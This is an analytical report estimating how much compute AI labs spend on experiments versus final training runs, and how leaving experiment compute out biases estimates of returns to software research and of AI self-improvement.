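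In a simplified version of the grid, with two of those assumptions and 13 learning rates, each model size needs 3 × 4 × 2 × 13 = 312 runs. The compute estimate assumes that each run processes 6.5 billion tokens and that models of every size have eight layers. The widest models had a width of 16,384. A standard model of that width, with the paper's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has 26.8 billion parameters.

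| Width | Parameters | Operations per run | Operations for 312 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 26.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 8,192 | 6.97 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^22 |
| 4,096 | 1.87 billion | 7.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 1,024 | 0.166 billion | 6.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^21 |

These four rows add up to about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. On H100s at 25% utilisation, that would take roughly 490,000 GPU-hours and cost just under $1 million at $2 an hour. This is an equivalent rental price rather than what Google paid, since Google makes its own AI chips. Everett implemented and ran all the experiments, so the total gives some idea of how much compute one researcher can use.

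Three quarters of the sum is in the top row, because one run at the largest size takes as many operations as about 160 runs at the smallest. You can therefore infer very little about total compute from "tens of thousands of models" without knowing how many were large. The simplified grid has 4,368 runs across all fourteen sizes, while "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The missing runs would make the total more than four times as high if they were spread evenly over the sizes, but would add less than a quarter if they were all at the smallest size in the table.

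The rule can also overestimate compute, because it assumes that every run finished. A learning rate that is too high can ruin a run early, and researchers often stop such runs to save compute.

### Runs that never reach the paper

An outsider who adds up the compute for the runs reported in a paper will miss the unreported runs, which can account for most of the project's total.

*DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on language models that pass text through the same layers several times, gives unusually good evidence of this. Its main results come from 16 training runs, covering two designs, two model sizes and four loop counts. For each design, the four small runs took about 37, 90, 145 and 200 GPU-hours, and the four medium ones took 95, 260, 420 and 620. Across both designs, these add up to 3,734 GPU-hours, which matches the paper's rounded total of 3,700.

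The developers disclose about 7,000 GPU-hours of exploratory work that they left out of the main paper, including variants of the method and further benchmark tests. The reported runs took only 35% of the project's 10,700 GPU-hours, so an outsider who counted only those runs would underestimate the total by a factor of almost three.

That factor comes from a single small project, so applying it elsewhere would be a guess. The direction of the bias is much safer to generalize. Even the 10,700 figure covers only a project that ended in a paper, and many projects don't. Adding up the compute for everything a lab has published therefore gives a lower limit on its experiment compute, probably far below the true total if the lab publishes little.

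### Early counts: LISA and BLOOM

Developers can avoid much of this problem by counting their own runs. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum went through the logs of all the training behind LISA, a 2018 model that analyzes the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days the project ran 4,789 jobs, which lasted from three minutes, for jobs that crashed, to nine days. Together they used 239,942 GPU-hours, while training the model once took 120 GPU-hours. At cloud prices, training one model cost $52 to $175 and the whole project cost $103,000 to $350,000.

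The final run was therefore 0.05% of the total. This share reflects LISA's small training run more than AI research in general. Researchers can fully retrain a model that needs only 120 GPU-hours to test almost every idea, which no company can do with a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, is closer to a modern case. A workshop of over a thousand researchers built it on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates the energy used by everything the workshop ran.

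| Work | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| Final 176-billion-parameter model | 37% |
| 104-billion-parameter model | 23% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 7% |
| 6-billion-parameter model | 4% |
| 1-billion-parameter model | 14% |
| Other models | 6% |
| Evaluation | 4% |
| Benchmarking, data processing and other tasks | 5% |

An intermediate model with 104 billion parameters used over 60% as much energy as the final one. The workshop also released some of its smaller models, whose training counts as final under this report's definitions. Counting all the work on the 1-billion-parameter model as final would raise the final-run share from 37% to 51%.

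The choice of unit makes a similar difference. The energy figure for the final run is its GPU-hours multiplied by the chip's rated power, so it doesn't measure how hard the chips worked. In GPU-hours, the final run's share was only 31% (1.08 of 3.46 million). The final run used A100 chips, while over 90% of the other GPU-hours were on older V100s. If an A100-hour counts as 2.5 V100-hours, about the ratio of their peak speeds, the final run's share was about half.

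### The OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI has published two accounts of its own development compute, with very different results. In the first, published in 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs for the early OLMo models. Those runs used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about half as much electricity as final training. About 70% of the development electricity went to experiments for the two largest model sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

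Development equal to half of final training is a third of the total, but later papers have reported it as half of the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which leaves development runs out of its own estimates, cites the OLMo work for the claim that they can make up at least half of the total footprint. The institute's second account makes the same mistake, though two of its three authors also worked on the first. The mistake doubles the ratio of development to final training, from 0.5 to 1.

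The second account covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) break down 8.34 million GPU-hours by stage. The stages include mid-training, which continues pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts, and preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development's share |
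|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

The final runs thus used about 18% of the GPU-hours, and development used 4.6 GPU-hours for every hour of final training. The total leaves out another 4.9 million chip-hours that the team used to generate and filter training data on a different supercomputer. That machine has a different type of chip, so the hours aren't comparable, but energy gives a rough conversion. Including the data work lowers the final runs' share of energy from 19% to 16%.

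Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the large increase in development's share of compute to the longer pipeline, because each added stage needs its own experiments. Their table only partly supports this. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning account for 24% of the development hours, and without those three stages development would still have taken 79% of the total. Even pretraining alone had a development share of more than two thirds, about twice the share for the earlier OLMo models. The team must also have done much more experimenting per unit of final pretraining, but the accounts don't show whether that was because the questions had become harder or because the institute had more chips.

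### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The best-known published cost of an AI model excludes research experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this as the price of creating the model and compared it with the budgets of American companies.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report states that its $5.576 million cost, calculated at a nominal price, covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure should therefore be compared with the roughly $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5's final training run, not with OpenAI's $5 billion spending on research.

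Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the excluded work cost. If the final run made up the same share of V3's development cost as it did for the early OLMo models, the total would be $8.4 million. At Olmo 3's share it would be $31 million, and at OpenAI's 2024 share it would be $58 million. These figures only illustrate how widely the total could vary given the published cost of the final run.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Over a full year, the same chips could supply 17.9 million GPU-hours, more than six times what the official training used. DeepSeek could have used them in the other ten months for experiments, serving customers or something else.

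DeepSeek later published costs for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a forerunner, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s and that R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour.

Treating this figure as the full cost of developing R1 would be an even worse mistake, because R1 was built on V3, which cost much more to train. Together, the two cost about $5.9 million, excluding experiments. The R1 paper reports that successful tests with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s persuaded the team to scale up, but its cost section doesn't give the hours used for those tests.

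### Comparison with commercial labs

| Project or company | Unit | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | GPU-hours | 0.05% |
| BLOOM | Energy | 37% |
| Early OLMo models | Energy | 67% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 18% |
| OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax | Dollars | 10% to 23% |

BLOOM and the early OLMo models used a much smaller share of their compute for development than companies do, but Olmo 3's share falls within the range Denain and Wu estimated for companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell take this match as corroboration. It provides some support, because a count of GPU-hours and an estimate from company accounts are unlikely to share the same errors. But the two also measure different things, so part of the match may be luck.

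The biggest difference is probably scope. A company's R&D bill covers everything it works on, including abandoned projects, while the Olmo 3 account covers one family of models. The final-run share would very likely be below 18% if the institute counted everything it ran that year, and might be well above 10% if OpenAI counted only a single successful model.

Open projects can also use other groups' findings. Most of the early OLMo models use a standard design similar to Meta's Llama, so the institute didn't have to search for an architecture from scratch. This may have kept their development share low, but I doubt it explains much, since the Olmo 3 team had even more published work to draw on and still used over four fifths of its GPU-hours for development.

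Missing records could matter more. The runs a project loses track of are nearly always development runs, because people don't forget the final run. A quick test on a colleague's machine or another cluster is easy to leave out, and each omission makes the final run's share of compute look too high. BLOOM seems especially prone to such omissions because it had a thousand participants, although almost all of its heavy computing had to go through one supercomputer.

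Measuring energy instead of money also understates development's share, but not by much. A rented chip costs the same per hour however much power it draws, and chips running experiments often draw less. For the early OLMo models, development took 33% of the energy but about 41% of the GPU-hours (680,000 of 1.65 million, a total that seems to leave out one model trained on another institution's machine). For Olmo 3 the two shares are nearly equal, at 81% of energy and 82% of GPU-hours. A correction of this size is too small to reduce a final-run share of 67% to 10%.

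A reason for caution about Olmo 3 itself is that reinforcement learning took only 8% of the GPU-hours in its final runs, whereas Reflection AI appears to have spent more than twice as many GPU-hours on it as on pretraining. If the Olmo 3 team had used reinforcement learning on that scale in its final runs, without any extra experiments, its final-run share would have been 38%. The team would presumably have needed more experiments, which would have lowered the share, but how much depends on whether small tests of reinforcement learning predict the results of large runs.

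## Estimating from cloud contracts, chip counts and electric power

Some AI companies publish neither a breakdown of their compute nor a bill that outsiders could divide up. In that case the usual method is to estimate how many chips a company uses, then multiply by assumed shares:

Experiment compute = total compute × R&D share × experiments' share of R&D

Outsiders have decent evidence for the first term. The other two are often guesses.

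For the first term, the best public source is Epoch AI's set of estimates for five developers, published in September 2026. They count compute in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. (The ratio of 2.3 used earlier for similar chips compares 16-bit speeds.)

### Three routes to a total

The first route starts from electric power. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 needs about 2,090. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s, so the estimate depends on how new the chips are. The estimate also covers only a single date. By this method, OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If growth was steady, the average over 2025 was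 about 900,000, so multiplying the year-end figure by a full year of hours would nearly double the estimate of OpenAI's compute for 2025.

The second route divides spending by a price. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, and assumed a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

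The price per chip-hour is the weak point in converting a bill into chip-hours, because one company can pay several prices at once. The short-term compute that made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour, applying the long-term price to the whole bill would overstate the chip-hours by a third.

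The third route starts from chip sales. Researchers estimate how many chips Nvidia, Broadcom and others sold to each buyer, then subtract those that aren't running yet and those that somebody else uses. Both corrections are large. Chips can spend months in storage or installation after the seller records the sale, and when purchases are growing fast, recent purchases make up much of the total. Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from other companies, so they would barely appear in a list of owners.

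These methods don't always agree. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 74% of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, and correcting for any such bias would widen the gap between the two percentages.

Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper or less efficient per watt. A rough calculation can test the first two explanations. Epoch AI converts the 1.4 gigawatts to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's quarterly costs imply spending of about $11 billion a year around the turn of 2026, or $1.10 per H100-equivalent hour. That is a little below the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's long contracts, but it seems possible for a fleet that was probably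 about half Amazon Trainium chips.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to its experiments

OpenAI is the easiest case, because it disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI applies two small corrections to the last figure:

1,900 megawatts × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 megawatts

The first factor allows for a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other building power, and the second allows for other errors in the figure. Epoch AI then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay. This works out at about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. An all-H100 fleet would have come to 1.34 million, and an all-GB200 fleet to 2.36 million.

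An estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending for 2025 gives 1.64 million chips. This is a useful check on the power-based estimate because errors in watts per chip and in the hourly price have no obvious connection. Both figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including those chips could raise the figures by as much as about 25%, but they aren't used for research.

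With Epoch AI's roughly even split between R&D and inference for 2025, R&D gets about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

There is no figure for experiments in 2025, so an estimate has to use a share from another year or a forecast. In 2024, 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than final training runs. With R&D at half of all compute, the same share in 2025 would be 45% of OpenAI's total, or 783,000 H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027, put research experiments at 5% of a leading company's compute in 2025. For OpenAI that would be 87,000 H100-equivalents.

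| Step | Range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 gigawatts | ±34 megawatts | 1.0 |
| Whether the figure includes building power | 0.73 to 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Other errors in OpenAI's figure | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.3 |
| Extra power for equipment around the servers | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Delay between sale and use, which affects the mix of chips | 0.83 to 1.16 | 1.4 |
| **All chips, with the steps above combined** | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 |
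| **Experiments' share of all compute** | 5% to 45% | 9.0 |

The assumed share of compute used for experiments contributes far more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Combining the extremes gives a range of 63,000 to 986,000 H100-equivalents for experiments. Even if OpenAI published an exact chip count, the high end would still be nine times the low end.

Part of that gap comes from different definitions. The 45% covers all R&D compute except final training runs, while Dean has separate categories for synthetic data (20% in 2025) and for running AI systems that help with research (3%). Subtracting those leaves 22%, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than four times the figure at 5%. The rest of the gap comes mostly from different estimates of training's share. Dean assigns 40% of all compute to training runs, while the 2024 split, applied to 2025, leaves only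 5% for final training runs.

The R&D share matters less. Raising it from 50% to the 62% implied by OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft would increase the upper share from 45% to 56%.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute is harder to estimate than OpenAI's. Outsiders have fairly good estimates of how many chips Google and Meta own, but both companies have other profitable uses for those chips, and neither publishes how many its lab gets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) started from the guess that each lab used roughly half of its parent's compute.

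For Google there is one useful disclosure. Its chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That doesn't mean the other half went to DeepMind. The cloud half includes much of the work of running DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, and the internal half includes search, advertising and everything else Google does with AI. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the first and 57% of the second:

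0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation, this gives 1.58 million for DeepMind, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. (It isn't even clear whether Google's "half" refers to power, dollars or computing speed.)

Other evidence doesn't narrow this much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, training and the consumer side of Gemini together could take up nearly all of the half of its compute that Google uses internally, leaving almost nothing for ads. Alphabet, Google's parent, also reports $16.76 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025. Most of this is shared AI research, but the figure includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. If half went to compute at Google's low internal cost, DeepMind would have had over a million H100-equivalents for R&D alone, which Epoch AI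 thinks may be too high.

Recommender systems are still the main competing use of Meta's AI chips. Early in 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but this includes non-AI spending, so recommenders may not have gotten most of the AI chips. Suppose 70% of capital spending was for AI and core business took 51% of the total. The 30% that wasn't for AI all counts as core business, so recommenders took the remaining 21 percentage points, which is 30% of the AI spending.

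Epoch AI estimated the lab's share at 33% to 80%, relying partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and acknowledges that the range is rough. Dean's estimate for late 2024 was around 30% for both labs. Epoch AI's ranges for that date start at 25% and run to about 80%, so they are consistent with Dean's estimate, but mainly because they are so wide.

The boundary is also blurry in practice. Meta's recommenders are now large transformers, the same kind of network that language models use, and some of DeepMind's research probably helps Google's ads. An experiment on network design could belong to either side. No public figures split either lab's compute between R&D and serving customers. Applying OpenAI's 5% and 45% to DeepMind's interval gives 50,000 to 1.15 million H100-equivalents for experiments, a range consistent with almost any account of how Google does research.

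### Contracts are mostly about later years

The biggest numbers in the news are contract totals. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity to train and run its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That averages more than $10 billion a year, but there's no reason to think the spending will be even. The total also combines R&D with serving customers, and even Anthropic's own staff may not know in 2026 how they will use a chip that arrives in 2031.

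Anthropic's total commitments are larger still. Forlini put them at $542 billion to $567 billion when the prospectus came out in late October, under contracts lasting from one to 20 years, some of which don't start until 2028 or later. An amendment two weeks later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Commitments are a poor measure of compute because they can rise by about 60% in two weeks without a matching rise in the compute Anthropic has.

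Some of this money may never be spent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that about $213.8 billion of an earlier total, $895.4 billion, was under agreements that someone could still terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed value. Contract values can therefore overstate or understate future compute. Minimum payments don't prove use, because Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with some exceptions.

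The payment schedule is more informative than the total. Of the $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That is less than 8% of the total, but about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. This suggests continued fast growth, though the $70.7 billion covers both research and serving customers, and payments can be due before the chips arrive.

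Actual spending gives a clearer picture. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, November 2026) estimates that spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because these figures are in dollars, expensive short-term capacity makes Anthropic's recent compute growth look faster than it is, while over longer periods better chips provide more compute per dollar and make growth look slower.

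### The shares in the AI 2027 forecast

When companies don't disclose how they split their compute, people tend to take a split from a forecast, and the one in AI 2027 is unusually detailed. Dean projected that a leading AI company would devote 35% of its compute to research experiments in the last quarter of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, while its total compute grew from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents to 15 million. Compute for experiments would therefore grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million. The change in share accounts for a factor of about nine in this 525-fold increase.

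The 35% is based on an argument about bottlenecks. In the scenario, AI systems take over most research labor during 2027. Ideas and code become plentiful and experiments become the scarce input, so the company moves compute to experiments from training and serving customers. Dean keeps the share for running the AI researchers at about 6%, because adding more of them would leave them competing for too few experiments. The argument is reasonable if the automation happens on that schedule. It is not independent evidence of how companies divide their compute today, and Dean labels the whole section "a best guess not an informed forecast".

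The starting point of 4% for experiments is also weakly supported. It corresponds to 10,000 H100s in use throughout 2024, or about 10^26 operations, and is justified essentially on the grounds that this would allow a good range of small and large experiments. The 40% for training runs is better supported, but the runs Dean describes add up to less than that. They are a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half, which total 650,000 chip-months. A fleet averaging 250,000 chips supplies 3 million chip-months in a year, so these runs would use about 22% of it. Moving the difference to experiments would raise their share from 4% to 22%.

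Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, published after the forecast, points in the same direction.

| Use of compute in 2024 | Dean's estimate (chips) | Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 7% (final runs only) |
| Other R&D | 25% | 66% |
| Serving customers, including monitoring | 35% | 26% |

The first two rows aren't strictly comparable, because Dean's training runs include attempts at a next-generation model that might never come out. Those attempts could account for some of the 33-percentage-point gap, but probably not all of it, since that would be a lot of abandoned training for one year.

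Dean's forecast of the split between R&D and serving customers was much more accurate. Dean expected serving customers and monitoring to take 30% of a leading company's compute in 2026, and Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to serving customers. The forecast of total compute was also good. Dean projected an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI's fleet probably averaged about 900,000. The spending forecast was less accurate, at $12.5 billion for 2025, when OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion.

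A well-informed forecaster got total compute about right but could easily have been wrong about experiment compute by a factor of five or more. The 35% is a forecast for late 2027 that can't be checked yet, so it shouldn't be used as a measured share in other people's calculations.

### Growth is easier to measure than the split

Many errors in estimates of the level of compute cancel out in the growth rate. If all of OpenAI's power figures included cooling, for example, its estimated chip count would be too high every year, but the growth rate would be nearly the same. Rounding distorts growth more because the early figures are small. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so capacity grew by a factor of between 2.2 and 4.3 in 2024. For 2025 the range is narrower, from 2.8 to 3.5.

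The power and spending estimates disagree somewhat again when converted to chips. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending, mostly because the two methods give different figures for the end of 2024. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so OpenAI grew faster than the supply of new chips by either estimate. An outsider can be fairly confident that OpenAI's compute grew between threefold and fivefold in 2025.

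Total compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate only if experiments' share of the total stays constant, and OpenAI's probably didn't. By Epoch AI's figures, R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and between 50% and 62% in 2025. If its total compute grew 4.5-fold, its R&D compute grew roughly 3.1- to 3.8-fold. This correction is possible only because journalists obtained some of OpenAI's accounts, and there is no equivalent data for DeepMind or Meta's lab.

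A company's power capacity, chip count and cloud bill don't show when it shifts compute from one use to another. If OpenAI had moved 100,000 H100-equivalents from ChatGPT to experiments on the last day of 2025, all three would have stayed the same. Yet its experiment compute would have more than doubled if it started at 5% of the fleet, or risen by 13% if it started at 45%.

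## What leaving out experiment compute does to estimates of research returns

Forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself depend on how much progress each extra unit of research input produces. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research input. If they count only staff as the input, they credit the staff with progress that also required fast-growing experiment compute.

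### The growth model

Most of this work uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe whole economies. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half as much compute, and let R be research input. Then

Growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

θ is a constant. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. λ measures the effect of doing more research at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the pace, for instance because people duplicate each other's work.

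The ratio r = λ/β is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input. If A has grown at a steady rate, the right-hand side must have stayed constant, so the rise in R^λ exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). That gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

One way to estimate the returns to research, r, is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and recommend it only for rough calculations. Growth rates here are natural logarithms of yearly multiples, so tripling every year is a rate of 1.10. In the US economy between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input grew 5.15%, so r was about 0.27.

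If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6, and the model implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, though it would stop applying before then. With β = 1.25 instead, r is 0.8, and successive doublings take 12, 14 and 17 months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 paper, calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle".

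### Why researchers count people

In the 2024 paper, the input to R for the chess program Stockfish was the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of optimization software, it was the number of different authors publishing relevant work.

The chess estimate counts experiments, but not how much compute each one took. It is also the lowest of the five, with r at 0.83 and a standard error of 0.15, while the median estimates for the other four fields are all above 1. I would expect this if counting people inflates r. But the fields differ in many other ways, and the efficiency data for each of the other four are a single average growth rate, so I wouldn't put much weight on the pattern.

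Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving growth in experiment compute as an example of an input that a study of software progress might miss. Epoch AI adds in its summary that if progress depends on experiments whose compute requirements don't fall much as software improves, the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth.

The main reason to count people anyway is that author lists and paper counts are public and go back decades. Companies keep their experiment compute secret, and the term has no agreed definition. The public estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each cover only about one year.

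Even a good series might not be enough, because experiment compute tends to rise along with staff and training compute, which makes it hard to tell statistically which of them caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ². In the US data, research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, which reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three. That is still enough to estimate the ratio r, but not λ and β separately. If a company's staff and experiment compute were as closely correlated, ten years of data would be equivalent to about half an observation for separating their effects.

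Replacing headcount with research spending wouldn't fix this by itself. Economists usually convert spending into an economy-wide research input by dividing it by researchers' wages. This counts money spent on chips as if it had hired people, and leaves out the fall in the price of computing.

### How large the bias is

Suppose software efficiency triples every year while staff grows 1.5-fold and experiment compute threefold, which is about how fast OpenAI's compute spending has grown. Counting staff alone gives

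r = ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.10 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.7

Now let research input depend on both:

R = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The weights here come from work on Anthropic's speed-up in 2026. The growth rate of R is the weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates, 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.45 × 1.10 = 0.72, so research input roughly doubles each year. That lowers r to 1.10 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.5.

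An r of 1.5 is above the threshold of 1, but that threshold assumes that AI can multiply the whole research input. If AI replaces only the labor and experiment compute stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles labor but multiplies R by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × r > 1. In this example 0.55 × r is 0.84, so progress slows down.

Leaving out experiment compute therefore understates how fast research input grew in the past and overstates how much of that input AI labor can supply in the future.

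The result also depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows, which is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of about 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for 6-fold growth and for a compute weight of two thirds.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | Only labor automated | Only labor automated, compute weight of two thirds |
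|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 6-fold | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.69 |

With the 0.55 and 0.45 weights, the break-even point is efficiency growth of about 3.7-fold a year, which is well inside the range of published estimates. Adding experiment compute to the model therefore leaves open whether progress would speed up, because a result that looked safe now depends on the exact numbers.

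Counting only staff overstates r whenever experiment compute grows faster than staff, and understates it when compute grows more slowly. If staff tripled every year and experiment compute grew 1.5-fold, the staff-only r would be 1.0 and the r for both inputs 1.4. Yet the figure for automating only labor would be 0.77, still below the staff-only estimate. The reason is that

Figure for automating only labor = growth of A ÷ (growth of labor + 0.45/0.55 × growth of compute)

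which is lower than the staff-only r as long as experiment compute has been growing at all. For the question of whether AI can speed itself up on fixed hardware, the bias reverses only if experiment compute has been shrinking.

### The same calculation for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this calculation with figures for OpenAI since late 2022. They put the growth rates at 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software efficiency, with a weight of 0.67 on compute. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.3, while counting both staff and compute gives 0.96. The difference is smaller than in the invented example because OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year. But because compute has two thirds of the weight, automating only labor would leave an r of 0.32, a third of 0.96.

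They also estimated r from the number of published papers, and they reduce that estimate to a third of its value too. The paper-based central estimates and ranges below are as Tadepalli reports them.

| Field | Research input | r | One third of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.63 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

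All the central estimates fall below 1, though a third of the top of the range for language models is still 1.07.

The weight of 0.67 on compute comes from OpenAI's budget. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on chips should buy as much progress as the last dollar spent on people, so each input's weight equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill used 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which make compute 59% of the total. Adjustments for equity, non-research staff and a broader definition of R&D raise that share to about 75%, and they used the middle of that range.

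The $1 billion is the amortised "research" line in the leaked documents. It is far less than the $4.5 billion that Epoch AI calculates, by subtraction, for all R&D compute other than final training runs. Using $4.5 billion with the same salaries would raise compute's share to 87%. Replacing the salaries with the $2.8 billion left in the audited accounts for staff and everything else would make it 62%. Both figures may be somewhat high, because some of the $4.5 billion didn't go to experiments. Still, a compute weight of 0.45 looks low for OpenAI in 2024.

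Leaving out research done outside OpenAI has the opposite effect. OpenAI learned from that research, especially from work in universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting it would lower the growth rate of the input and raise r, so Ho and Whitfill think the true returns may well be higher than their estimates. But they note that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful if they don't work at the scale of frontier models.

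### Can researchers replace experiments?

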